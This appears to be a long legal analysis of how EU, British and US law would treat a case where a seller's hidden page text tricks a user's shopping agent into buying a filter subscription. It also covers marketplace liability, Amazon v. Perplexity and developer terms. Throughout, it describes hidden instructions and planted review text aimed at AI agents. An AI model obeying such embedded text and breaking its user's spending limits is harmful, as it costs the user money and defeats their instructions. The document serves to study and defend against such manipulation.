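European law also has to deal with a claim that no person read, but it gives the filter user more ways around the problem. The main statute is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which every member state has written into its national law. The directive applies to any business that targets EU consumers, even from outside the EU, according to the explanatory text of the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Since a 2019 amendment, member states must let harmed consumers claim compensation and, where relevant, a lower price or an end to the contract.

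### How the directive tests a practice

A court first checks a blacklist of practices that are always unfair. If the practice isn't on the list, the court considers whether it was misleading or aggressive. If it was neither, the court applies a general clause, under which a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and is likely to materially distort the economic behaviour of the average consumer "whom it reaches or to whom it is addressed".

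The law defines professional diligence as the skill and care that consumers can reasonably expect from a trader, in line with honest market practice and good faith. A practice materially distorts behaviour if it impairs a consumer's ability to make an informed decision so much that they take a transactional decision they would not otherwise have taken. A transactional decision is any decision a consumer makes about whether, how and on what terms to buy, pay for, keep or dispose of a product, or to use a contractual right, including a decision to do nothing.

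The filter seller's hidden line plainly falls short of professional diligence, since an honest trader wouldn't put false statements about fit where customers can't see them. The rest of the general clause is harder to satisfy. The line reached no consumer, because the seller wrote it for software. It also didn't impair the user's own ability to decide, because the user never considered the plan.

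Article 6, on misleading actions, suits the case better because it treats false information separately from deceptive presentation. A page that contains nothing false is misleading only if its presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer. False information on one of the listed subjects only has to be likely to cause the average consumer to take a different transactional decision. Those subjects include "the need for a service, part, replacement or repair", which nearly describes the hidden line. Read literally, Article 6 doesn't require anyone to have believed the falsehood. A court could still object that false information can change a consumer's decision only through the consumer's own thinking.

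A seller gains little by claiming an honest mistake. In *CHS Tour Services* (2013), an Austrian travel agency had advertised exclusive bookings at certain hotels. The agency had been careful, but the claim was false because the hotels had broken their promises to it. The EU's Court of Justice held that a misleading claim is unfair whether or not the trader was careless. A filter seller that accidentally left an old compatibility note in its page would therefore be in much the same position as one that wrote the note on purpose.

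A small loss doesn't help the seller either. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), a Hungarian cable company gave one customer the wrong date for the period his last bill covered, so he paid two providers for the same days. The Court held that one false statement to one person can be an unfair practice, and that it didn't matter whether he could have found the right date himself.

### Whose decision the design has to change

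Under Article 6, then, the case depends on finding a transactional decision that the hidden line was likely to change. The line could not have changed the user's decision to delegate, which is the most obviously human candidate, because the filter user had already delegated when the agent opened the listing. Delegation is the relevant decision when the developer misleads people about what its agent can do. The Court of Justice reads "transactional decision" broadly, and in *Trento Sviluppo* (2013) it included a shopper's decision to enter a shop, which is similar to handing a purchase to an agent.

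The agent placed its order after reading the page, so the page could change the order. The seller will argue that the directive covers decisions "taken by a consumer". On this view, the user made only one decision, to buy a filter without a subscription, and the hidden line did not change that decision, even though the software then did something else.

As with misrepresentation, that argument is awkward for a seller that can keep the $87 only if the order was the user's own act. An order could in theory bind a consumer without being the consumer's decision, but it would be odd to use that distinction to deny protection to the person who has to pay. The definition of a transactional decision also doesn't specify how the consumer must reach that decision. The better view is that an order placed for a consumer, with the consumer's money, is the consumer's transactional decision. The Court of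 Justice has not yet ruled on the point.

The seller's reading would also make protection depend on the agent's autonomy setting. If the agent had told the user that the filter needed a plan and asked for approval of the $63, the user would have made a decision based on a false claim, and Article 6 would clearly apply. A user who let the agent order alone would get no protection, although the seller had done the same thing to both. More people would go unprotected as more delegated fully. Busch cites estimates that agents could handle 10% to 20% of online purchases by 2030.

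For the payments on days 30 and 60, a misleading omission is the more natural claim. Paying and choosing not to cancel are both transactional decisions, but the user did neither knowingly. If the seller never told the user that the plan existed, it withheld information the user needed to decide whether to cancel. This claim would cover only the $58 from those two payments, and it would fail if the seller had sent the user a clear receipt on day 1.

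### The average consumer and the average agent

The law defines the average consumer as reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect, though critics have long objected that few real people shop like that. In *Compass Banca* (2024), the Court of Justice made the standard more realistic. An Italian lender had sold personal loans together with unrelated insurance, and the Italian authorities argued that framing the two as a package took advantage of its customers. The Court held that judges may consider cognitive biases if they are shown to be likely to affect even a reasonably careful person enough to materially distort that person's behaviour. It also held that such a joint offer isn't always unfair.

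The ruling helps an authority challenge the pre-ticked box, which relies on the default effect. Human visitors see the same box as the agent, so the authority can prove that it is unfair by its effect on them. Cuvin and colleagues' tests of how sneaking affects people are the kind of evidence the Court had in mind, though an authority would need results for this page or one like it. Whether the box also works on agents would then affect only the amount of compensation due. The seller would have a better defence if the listing showed the plan's price prominently, because fewer people would overlook the box.

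No such shortcut exists for the hidden line, since it has no effect on human visitors. *Compass Banca* doesn't directly cover an agent's errors either, because they aren't the consumer's cognitive biases. But the Court based its ruling on the view that the average consumer should not be a purely theoretical figure, which also supports considering how people actually shop, including through software.

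Busch has asked whether the law needs a separate test for the average agent, but thinks too little is known about how agents behave to answer yet. Such a test would also be hard for judges to apply. The directive's preamble states that the average consumer is not a statistical concept, so judges may rely on their own judgement of how a typical person would react. Their experience as consumers doesn't tell them how an agent would react, so they would need test results for almost every case. Those results would depend heavily on which agents the tester picked, because susceptibility to dark patterns varies widely even among agents that run on the same model, as Ersoy and colleagues found.

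A court could avoid that spread by imagining a reasonably competent agent, just as it imagines a reasonably careful person. Sellers would know roughly what to expect. But the test would leave people with cheap or outdated agents unprotected, even against deliberate lies, and a seller's liability would change with each new generation of models.

The directive contains a simpler solution, similar to the FTC's approach to targeted groups. When a trader directs a practice at a particular group of consumers, the court considers how it affects the group's average member. The hidden line can only work on people who shop through agents that read page code, so those people are the group. The court would still be considering the effect on a consumer, and the failings of commonly used agents would count among the facts about how that consumer shops. The invented rerun would be good evidence if the user's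 agent was popular. Someone would still have to choose which agents to test, but only from those the seller's customers use.

Treating agent users as a vulnerable group would be a mistake. The directive protects groups who are vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity", and people who use agents usually aren't credulous, even though their agents may be easy to mislead.

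### The platform and AI statutes

Two newer EU statutes ban manipulation, but neither does much to restrict a seller's listing. Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries, prohibits interfaces that deceive or manipulate people or otherwise impair their ability to make "free and informed decisions". It binds only online platforms, so it might apply to the marketplace but not to the filter seller. It also excludes any practice that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers. *Digital Fairness in the EU*, from the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, calls the result a partial ban.

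Because of the exclusion, Article 25 would add protection against machine-directed patterns only if a court read "consumer" narrowly in the directive and the equivalent term broadly in Article 25. If the directive covers the hidden line, Article 25 doesn't apply. If the directive doesn't cover it because no consumer was misled, Article 25 has the same problem, since it protects the people who use the platform and their decisions.

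Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. It does not cover the filter case, because the seller manipulated an AI system with a line of hidden text, which is not itself an AI system. Even if the seller had used an AI system to write the line, Article 5 applies only where the manipulation causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, and $87 would hardly qualify. *From Dark Patterns to Fair Play*, an analysis by the law firm Goodwin, finds that the AI Act covers only a small subset of the technology consumers encounter.

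### The British Act

Britain replaced its version of the directive with the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose rules on unfair practices took effect in April 2025. The Act largely keeps the European tests. For instance, a misleading action is unfair if it is likely to cause the average consumer to take a transactional decision they would not otherwise have taken. British courts may take *Compass Banca* into account but don't have to follow it.

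CMS explains that the Act defines a commercial practice broadly, as anything a trader does or fails to do in promoting or supplying products to consumers. That definition is wide enough to include text that only software reads. CMS mainly considers how the Act applies to agent developers. It raises the possibility of practices that consumers can't see and that exist to trick their agents, but doesn't settle how the Act applies to them. The firm found no British guidance on shopping agents and calls the law "uncertain and untested".

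The hidden line is false information about a product, so the case in Britain again depends on whether the agent's order is the consumer's decision. The Fraud Act already covers lies told to machines, which gives a British court an extra reason to accept that it is. It would be strange if the same lie were a crime but not an unfair practice. But the crime requires dishonesty, so this argument would apply only to a seller that knew the line was false.

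The Act's biggest change is in enforcement. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can now decide that a business has broken consumer law without first going to court. It can fine the business up to £300,000 or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and order it to compensate customers. For any seller with a turnover below £3 million, the maximum fine is £300,000, so a small filter shop can't treat it as a minor cost.

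The user also has a private remedy. The 2024 Act kept older rights that let a consumer undo a contract within 90 days if a misleading action was a significant factor in their decision to enter it. The filter user noticed the charges on day 75, so they would have about two weeks left to reject the plan. Showing that the line was a significant factor is easier than showing that it decided the order, which could not be proved from the invented rerun. The user would still have to persuade the court that a decision made through software was theirs.

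### A rule written for digital assistants

The European Law Institute's model rules avoid the question of who made the decision. Article 23(a) protects a digital assistant's ability "to perform its functions". The equivalent passage in Article 25 of the DSA concerns people's ability to make free and informed decisions, and there are good reasons to drop those words for software. People's free decisions matter because their autonomy is worth protecting for its own sake. An agent has no comparable autonomy in a purchase, and a good one is supposed to do what the user asked, not decide freely. A court that had to determine whether an agent had decided freely would also face a philosophical dispute that has no bearing on who should pay for a filter plan.

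A court can test whether an agent performed its function. The filter agent's function was to buy a filter for at most $40 without a subscription. In the invented rerun, it failed to do this far more often on the original page than on the page without either manipulative feature. Under Article 23(a), that difference would be enough evidence of impairment, and the court would not need to identify a transactional decision or decide what an average consumer would have done.

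The rule depends, though, on who defines the agent's function. If the developer's terms described the agent as a tool for completing purchases, it still worked as described despite the hidden line. The user's mandate is a better reference point than the developer's terms. Using it is fair to sellers, even though they usually can't see it, because they can know that false product information will interfere with almost any instruction a buyer could give. The pre-ticked box is a harder case because some users would have wanted the plan. In that case, the rule should apply only if the design was one-sided in the seller's favour, as the filter seller's box was.

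### The proposed general ban in the Digital Fairness Act

The model rules have no legal force, but the proposed Digital Fairness Act (DFA) would be binding if Parliament and the member states adopt it. The DFA would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that keeps the directive's substance and applies in every member state without national legislation. Article 10 would add a general ban on manipulative interfaces. As EU Internet Law & Policy Blog explains, the ban would apply to every trader with an online interface, so it would cover the sellers that the DSA leaves out.

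Article 5(4)(c) would make this ban easier to enforce. Any breach of the proposal's new digital fairness obligations would automatically count as unfair, so nobody would also have to prove a lack of professional diligence. A filter seller could no longer defend its pre-ticked box by showing that most of its competitors use one. The user could also seek the remedies for unfair practices.

Article 10 prohibits interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or likely to "otherwise materially distort the economic behaviour of consumers". Software isn't a consumer, so the first half doesn't help with the hidden line unless the agent passes the lie on to the shopper. The second half is more promising because "otherwise" implies that behaviour can be distorted without the consumer being deceived or manipulated, and a person who pays $63 instead of $34 has behaved differently in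 economic terms.

The seller has three replies. The first and most technical concerns the definition of distorting economic behaviour, which under the present directive means impairing the consumer's ability to make an informed decision. If the DFA keeps that definition, the second half of Article 10 will also depend on whether the consumer's own ability to decide was impaired. The user would have to argue that people who shop through an agent use it to make informed decisions, so giving it false information impairs their ability to make them.

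The seller can also point to Articles 26 and 27 of the proposal, which deal expressly with software that makes contracts for consumers but regulate the businesses that offer it. According to Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, the Commission's impact assessment relied on Busch's work on agents. So the Commission knew that sellers could manipulate agents and still wrote Article 10 to protect only "consumers". But Articles 26 and 27 also help the user. The DFA defines an automated system as software that can decide and act with legal effect without human intervention. If the law accepts that consumers make contracts in this way, it can hardly exclude those contracts from their economic behaviour.

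The seller's weakest reply would be that invisible text is not part of an interface. The DSA defines an online interface as any software, including a website or part of one, and a court would probably use the same definition here. That definition would cover page code and perhaps a direct data connection.

On balance, a court should read Article 10 as covering the hidden line, but the text doesn't guarantee that reading. Article 29 is a possible fallback. It would prohibit conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the digital fairness obligations, according to Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. A page that makes an agent ignore its user's limits arguably undermines the developer's duty to let users set them. But a court might well decide that Article 29 only stops traders from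 evading their own duties.

It would be safer to add a few words to Article 10 extending it to software that acts for consumers, and to do so before Parliament and the member states adopt the regulation. Dolejš reports that countries would have only limited room for stricter national rules, so a member state that noticed the gap after adoption might be unable to close it alone.

### The ten blacklisted designs

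The proposed blacklist in Annex I has 62 entries, and ten of them are dark patterns, Dolejš writes. The ten include creating an impression of scarcity, presenting the refusal of an offer as the wrong choice, and making it seem that the consumer has no option except the highlighted one. For scarcity, The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) gives the example of falsely claiming that a product is almost sold out. Euronews also found fake notifications in the leaked draft.

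An authority would not have to prove that a design on this list affects the average consumer, so the problem of the average agent would not arise. The hidden line resembles the "no other option" design, because it falsely presented the plan as the only way to get a working filter. But that entry concerns how things appear to a consumer looking at highlighted options, and the filter page gave no such impression to anyone looking at it. Courts tend to read absolute bans narrowly, so the user can't be sure this one would apply. The pre-ticked box doesn't resemble any of the listed designs, but it hardly needs to, because consumers already have a right to recover payments for pre-ticked extras.

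The Commission could later add patterns to the list by delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers granted by the legislature. Sibony and colleagues welcome this power but want it to cover the whole blacklist, including offline practices. It seems ideal for dealing with machine-directed patterns, since sellers can invent them faster than Parliament can legislate, but under the EU treaties a delegated act can't change the essential elements of a law. If Article 10 protects only consumers, a seller could argue that banning tricks on software would extend the law to something new. This is another reason to settle in Article 10 itself whether it covers such tricks.

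### How far the proposal closes the gap

In July 2026, four months before the Commission published the proposal, Busch found that EU law protects consumers from dark patterns but gives their agents no equivalent protection. This accurately describes the statutes, none of which mentions manipulated agents, but a user whose agent was manipulated may still have a claim. The box is unlawful because of its effect on people, and there is a good argument that the hidden line is a misleading action.

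Busch was more positive after the proposal appeared. In a collection of expert reactions in *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), he calls it the largest reform of European consumer law in 20 years and lists buying agents among the gaps it closes. The new rules on agents are meant to keep consumers in control of automated purchases. They would not have protected the filter user, who had already exercised control by setting a price limit and refusing subscriptions, but who lacked protection against a seller that could get round those limits. The July finding is therefore still largely true of the proposal's text.

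In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), an adviser at the campaign network European Digital Rights makes a similar criticism of the proposal as a whole, welcoming the new prohibitions but objecting that it leaves too much of the work to users. The objection is strong for agent purchases because, although settings help against an agent's ordinary mistakes, users can't configure an agent against a trick they can't see.

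Apple, Google, TikTok and other technology companies, by contrast, told the Commission before the proposal came out that existing law already dealt with these harms, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. They are mostly right about the filter seller's box but much less convincing about the hidden line, because the user's claim there depends on a reading of "transactional decision" that no court has confirmed.

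Some academics and consumer groups wanted to change the basic concepts instead of adding new bans. The DSA Observatory (2026) proposed a standard of "digital professional diligence", which a trader would breach by exploiting its advantages over consumers online. BEUC, the European federation of consumer groups, used its checklist *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) to call for a definition of the average consumer that reflects how vulnerable everyone can be online. The Commission kept the general clause and made a smaller change in Article 5(3), which would let courts consider a "specific misfortune or circumstance" that impairs a consumer's judgement. None of these changes would help the filter user much, whose judgement was not impaired. A broader duty of diligence would help only if it also covered how traders treat the software their customers use.

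### Fines and timetable

The DFA would let the Commission itself fine businesses, but only for the largest cross-border infringements. National authorities would keep their current powers in coordinated EU cases.

| Law | Who imposes the fine | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Directive, in coordinated EU cases | National authorities | At least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned, or at least €2 million if the turnover is unknown |
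| DFA, in coordinated EU cases | National authorities | The same |
| DFA, for widespread infringements with a "Union dimension" | European Commission | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| British Act of 2024 | CMA or a court | £300,000 or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

Under the current rules on cross-border enforcement, an infringement has a Union dimension if it harms consumers in at least two-thirds of the member states, together containing at least two-thirds of the EU's population. A single filter seller would rarely meet that condition, so its main risk is a national fine. With a turnover of €5 million in the countries concerned, its maximum fine in a coordinated case would be at least €200,000. If a seller's sales are all in one country, the fine depends on national law.

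Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the Commission estimates in its impact assessment that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion in consumer harm each year, including the value of lost time. The estimate covers the whole package, so it doesn't show how much manipulated agents cost their users.

Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions. The regulation would apply 12 months after it enters into force, which EU Internet Law & Policy Blog considers short given how many interfaces businesses would have to redesign. Under the timetable that accompanies the statements by Busch and colleagues, it would be fully binding by 2030 at the latest. Until then, a disputed purchase like the filter user's falls under the directive, and the outcome of a case over the hidden line depends on whether a national court accepts the agent's order as the user's decision.

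## Deciding when the marketplace answers for a seller's design

A claim against the filter seller is worth little if the seller has closed its account and disappeared. The marketplace is easier to find and probably has more money. Its liability depends mostly on who made the part of the page that caused the purchase, because American and European law both protect companies that host what other people post.

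### A box in the marketplace's own checkout

Under section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996, courts can't treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. This protection doesn't cover content the service helped to create. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applied that limit to a flat-sharing website that made users answer questions about their sex, sexual orientation and children. The court held that the site had no immunity for those questions, because it wrote them and required answers, but that it was immune for what users wrote in an open comment box.

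A pre-ticked box that the marketplace built into its checkout resembles the compulsory questions. The seller set the plan's price, but the marketplace decided that a buyer who does nothing accepts the plan. If sellers can choose a ticked or an unticked box, the marketplace can argue that it supplied a neutral tool. That argument is weaker if sellers get the ticked box by default.

The result is similar in the EU. Article 6 of the DSA protects a host only for information it stores at a user's request, which doesn't include the marketplace's own checkout. The marketplace is also a trader, so an authority can apply unfair-practice law to it directly. The separate rerun figure for the box, assumed to be 72%, would be enough to show that the marketplace's design probably caused the order.

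### Hidden text in a seller's listing

Because the seller wrote the false line about the fit, section 230 probably defeats any claim in the United States that the marketplace should have caught it. Complaining to the marketplace first makes no difference. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an anonymous user posted offensive T-shirt advertisements with Zeran's phone number. Zeran complained repeatedly, but the appeals court held that America Online was immune even after it knew about the advertisements.

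But marketplaces process transactions as well as publish listings. In *HomeAway v. Santa Monica* (2019), the Ninth Circuit upheld a city rule against processing bookings for unlicensed holiday homes, because rental sites could obey it without policing their listings. The same reasoning fits ROSCA's duty to get express consent, which falls on whoever charges the consumer. If the marketplace charges the card $29 a month, it arguably has that duty no matter who wrote the listing. This is the best argument under American law for holding the marketplace liable, but it is untested, and only the FTC or a state attorney general could sue on it. The user could sue over a promise the marketplace made, such as a purchase guarantee.

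A marketplace may also lose its immunity by rewriting the listing. If its AI tool summarises the product and repeats the false claim that the filter needs a plan, the marketplace has arguably helped to create that claim. Courts haven't settled how section 230 applies to text that a company's AI system writes.

Complaints matter much more in the EU, where Article 6 protects the marketplace only while it doesn't know about the illegal content. For protection against a damages claim, it must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it knows, it must remove the content quickly to keep the protection. It can also lose the protection by taking an active part in the sale. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice gave two examples of this: optimising how an offer appears and promoting it. Britain still has an older version of this exemption.

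Under a further exception in Article 6, a marketplace can't use the exemption against consumer law claims if it presents a sale in a way that would make an average consumer think the marketplace, or someone under its control, is the supplier. When an agent buys over a direct data connection, the user may see only a confirmation with the marketplace's name on it, so a marketplace that leaves the seller's name out of the data it sends to agents risks liability for the seller's lie.

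Protecting the host is fairer if the user can find the seller. Article 30 of the DSA requires marketplaces, other than small ones, to collect a trader's name, address, contact details, proof of identity and payment account details before letting it sell to consumers. They must make best efforts to check this information, and they must show buyers who the trader is. If a marketplace skips the checks and the filter seller can't be traced, the user could claim compensation under Article 54 for losses caused by the breach. The US INFORM Consumers Act imposes similar duties, but only for sellers with at least 200 sales and $5,000 in revenue over 12 months.

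### Text in a review or advertisement

If a competitor or a stranger puts the line in a customer review, Section 230 protects the marketplace just as it does for the listing. In the EU, the marketplace is hosting another user's content, so it is again not liable until it knows about the line. British law goes further and requires a business that publishes reviews to take reasonable and proportionate steps to keep out fake ones. A false review addressed to AI systems could well count as fake, but a real customer's honest review with a command added might not.

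Advertisements are riskier for the marketplace in Europe, because it sells the space and often decides which shoppers see which ones. eBay lost its protection because of similar promotion. In the United States, a marketplace doesn't lose its immunity just by selling the space, but it would by writing the advertisement.

The user is worst off when a third party wrote the text that manipulated the agent. Liu's simulated bookings showed that planted reviews are a real threat. A seller who knew nothing about the text can probably hold the user to the contract, and the marketplace may be immune. That would leave the user with a complaint only against the developer whose agent followed the review.

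### Notice of text that nobody can see

A moderator who opens the filter listing will find nothing wrong with its description. A useful notice has to let that person find the line and see that it is false, without using an agent. It should include:

- the address of the listing and the exact words of the line
- where the line is in the page's code and what hides it, such as white lettering or a position off the screen
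- a dated copy of what the agent received
- evidence that the claim is false, such as the manufacturer's compatibility list
- the order that followed and the instruction it broke

Article 16 of the DSA requires a notice to include a reasoned explanation, the exact location of the content, the sender's name and email address, and a statement of good faith. A notice gives the marketplace actual knowledge only if a diligent host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. The false claim about the fit should meet this test, because anyone can check it against the manufacturer's list. A planted command with no false statement is harder to assess, since the moderator would have to decide whether it breaches professional diligence. It may be quicker to report the command under the marketplace's own rules, if they forbid hidden text.

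Few users could write such a notice, because they never saw the line. The developer is the natural sender, because it has the records and faces the same problem with every other customer whose agent visits the listing.

### What a marketplace could scan for

The DSA bars governments from imposing a general duty to monitor everything users post. A marketplace that voluntarily checks for illegal listings doesn't lose its liability exemption just for doing so. But an alert that identifies an illegal listing can still give the marketplace knowledge of it, so the marketplace could lose the exemption if it ignores the alert.

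The cheapest measure is to stop hidden text at upload. A marketplace controls the page template, so it can accept plain text from sellers and strip out any styling that would hide words. Sellers could still put text in fields that people don't normally see, such as image descriptions, and the marketplace can't simply delete those because blind shoppers need them. Software could flag a hidden field for human review when it mentions a price, a subscription or compatibility and the visible listing doesn't. It could also search for phrases addressed to AI systems.

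Altered photographs and commands in ordinary-looking prose would get past such rules. To catch them, the marketplace could run test agents on new listings and compare what they buy with and without the seller's text. At the price of the decision models in the grocery experiment, one run on each of a million listings would cost about $1,000. The marketplace could then repeat the test where the agent chose something odd. It would be reasonable to expect a large marketplace to test subscription listings this way, since one mistaken purchase can lead to repeated charges.

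### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon would rather keep other companies' agents out altogether. Its lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity led to the first federal appeals court ruling on how the US anti-hacking law applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

Perplexity released the Comet web browser in 2025. Its optional agent, the Assistant, takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step. Before the release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not use Amazon's store. Browsers identify themselves to websites with a short text called a user-agent string, and Perplexity chose not to use one that would reveal the agent. Amazon alleges that Comet sent the same string as Google Chrome,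 according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Amazon also alleges that Perplexity updated the software within 24 hours to get around a technical block, Total Retail reports. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly altered the string to evade the block.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California statute. On 9 March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the case is decided. She had earlier indicated that the decision was close. She found strong evidence that Comet entered password-protected accounts with the customer's permission but without Amazon's. The order barred Perplexity from using agents in those accounts and required it to destroy the data it had obtained there, according to eWeek's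 *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*.

The injunction never took effect. Chesney had delayed it for seven days so that Perplexity could appeal, and the Ninth Circuit suspended it on 16 March, a day before it was due to start, as Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reported. The appeals court later extended the suspension until it decides the appeal.

On 4 August, a panel of three judges cancelled the injunction. Judge Milan Smith's opinion (2026) in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* depends on the meaning of "accesses". The CFAA punishes whoever intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. That can't be the Assistant, because the statute refers to persons and the Assistant is a tool. The panel found that Perplexity didn't use the tool to enter Amazon's computers either, because the browser on the user's computer, not Perplexity's servers, communicates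 directly with them. So the user accesses the store with the Assistant's help, and Perplexity doesn't gain entry merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

Amazon had argued that the Assistant's autonomous actions should count as Perplexity's because Perplexity's servers direct it. It relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit held a company liable for causing messages to be sent on Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop. Smith replied that the Ninth Circuit had assumed access without discussing it. He also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute against liability. On Amazon's reading, ordinary customers could have faced prosecution for helping Perplexity access the store.

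The panel also found Amazon's evidence of harm unpersuasive. Amazon argued that the Assistant might not pick the best price or delivery method, which would damage Amazon's reputation with customers. The panel considered this too abstract because the customers had chosen to use the Assistant.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to the legal writer Kit Yona. *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon then filed an amended complaint in the district court on 21 September that accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court and relies on contract law instead of hacking law. The accusation could matter because the panel ruled only on the facts before it and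 left open whether Perplexity might control the Assistant in a way that amounts to entry. The district court does not appear to have ruled on the new complaint by early December.

### What the ruling means for manipulated purchases

The panel also left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions on other grounds, including tort law, which covers most civil wrongs outside contract. The case did not involve a manipulated purchase. Sellers will still quote the description of the agent as a tool to argue that an order it places is the user's own act.

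Users can also quote the CFAA ruling to argue that a lie told to the agent was told to them. If the user is the one visiting the store, the store sent its page to the user, including the parts written for machines. However, the ruling doesn't bind a court interpreting consumer law.

The Ninth Circuit's reasoning is less helpful against planted commands. Prosecutors might want to treat a seller as a hacker for using hidden text to instruct someone's agent. The seller could answer that Perplexity also sent instructions to an agent, and the court did not consider this to be entering a computer. Prosecutors could reasonably reply that Perplexity's instructions carried out the user's request, whereas the seller's defeat it. But that difference concerns permission, and the panel decided only what counts as access.

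### Banning agents and still taking their orders

Marketplaces have several reasons for blocking agents, some better than others. An agent logged in to an account can see saved addresses, payment methods and past orders, and a page elsewhere on the web could hijack it. When Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse in September 2026, it complained that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. According to Constantin, Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent can't see passwords. Amazon also has a commercial motive, because agents skip much of the advertising that earned it about $68.6 billion in 2025. PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban* reports that Perplexity said in court that agents "don't have eyeballs". Amazon has agents of its own, and TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that it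 plans to block Google's and OpenAI's as well.

The Ninth Circuit noted that its ruling doesn't stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service. A customer who breaks those terms may lose their account or have an order cancelled. That doesn't mean the marketplace can accept the order, keep its commission and refuse to answer for its own unlawful design. In the EU, contract terms can't take away rights under the Consumer Rights Directive, so a ban on agents wouldn't stop the filter user from recovering the $87. The preamble to the proposed Digital Fairness Act would confirm that using an agent waives no consumer rights, even when the agent acts alone, according to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026). In Britain, the law firm Bristows notes that the Competition and Markets Authority's guidance on agents raises no doubt about the validity of contracts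 that agents make.

American users have less protection from a marketplace's terms, which may require arbitration or limit damages whether or not they also ban agents. The FTC isn't a party to those terms and can act regardless, though a marketplace could argue that users could have avoided the harm by obeying the ban. That argument deserves some weight if the marketplace enforces the ban and the agent disguised itself, but very little if the marketplace recognised the agent and took the order anyway.

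A marketplace with a real ban on shopping agents should be excused only from adapting honest pages to them. If a disguised agent misreads a clear price, the marketplace has done nothing wrong.

### Keeping agents out by misleading them

The European Law Institute's work on digital assistants includes a principle against barriers to consumers using them. The principle isn't law, and shops are generally free to refuse agents, subject to competition law. It is attractive when a dominant marketplace wants to block agents to protect its advertising, because users would lose the comparison shopping that agents are good for. But a shop shouldn't have to admit an agent that hides what it is or handles passwords carelessly. Total Retail advises retailers to base restrictions on safety and fraud and to keep these reasons separate from competitive ones. A sensible rule would draw the same distinction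 and require the shop to state what an agent must do to be admitted.

A marketplace that is free to refuse an agent still isn't free to lie to it. Suppose the marketplace shows agents a price of $44 for the $34 filter, so that any agent with a $40 limit won't buy it. The user hears that the filter is too expensive and buys a worse one elsewhere. The marketplace has given the customer a false price through the customer's software, and consumer law protects the decision not to buy. A false "out of stock" message would have the same effect.

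By contrast, a hidden instruction can be honest if it tells agents to stop and let their users know that the store doesn't accept agents. An instruction to give up without telling the user is worse, because the user may conclude that the store had nothing suitable. Amazon's block on Muse avoids this problem because a pop-up tells customers that an unauthorised agent is breaking the store's conditions, and they can still buy the filter themselves.

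## Deciding when the agent's developer answers

The developer is the only business in the purchase that agreed to work for the user, and its software broke the user's instructions. But the developer didn't write the hidden line, and it gained only a commission. Busch finds that existing EU rules give little guidance on how to divide such a loss among the consumer, the developer and the trader. American and British law have no special rule for it. A user who wants the developer to pay therefore has to rely on older kinds of claim, and the developer's terms may restrict several of them.

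### What OpenAI's terms promise

OpenAI's agents, for example, can already pay for things. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) have a section on "dots", the company's personal agents, that makes users responsible for what a dot does and for the transactions it makes on their behalf. Users must give clear instructions, set appropriate limits, review the agent's actions and watch their accounts. If they find an error, they must promptly raise it with their bank or payment provider. In that section, OpenAI doesn't promise that a dot will keep to a spending limit, and it doesn't offer a refund for a purchase that exceeds one. If the filter developer had similar terms, it would point out that the user took 75 days to notice the charges.

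These rules add to a general contract that depends on where the user lives. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) cover American users, and its *Europe Terms of Use* cover users in the EU, Britain and a few other countries.

| | American terms | European and British terms |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | "As is", without warranties | Reasonable skill and care |
| Liability to consumers | At most $100 or the past 12 months' fees, whichever is greater, and nothing for indirect or consequential losses | No fixed cap; even after acting diligently, OpenAI remains responsible for losses that its breach caused or that were reasonably foreseeable |
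| Disputes | Individual arbitration or small claims court | Local courts |
| Governing law | California | The user's place of residence |

The American cap wouldn't reduce an $87 claim, but if the plan charged a fourth time and the loss reached $116, a user on a free account couldn't recover all of it. The exclusion of consequential losses could be a bigger obstacle to the claim. The developer would argue that money paid to a filter seller is only a consequence of using the agent. The user has the better argument, because a wrong purchase is about as direct a loss as a shopping agent can cause.

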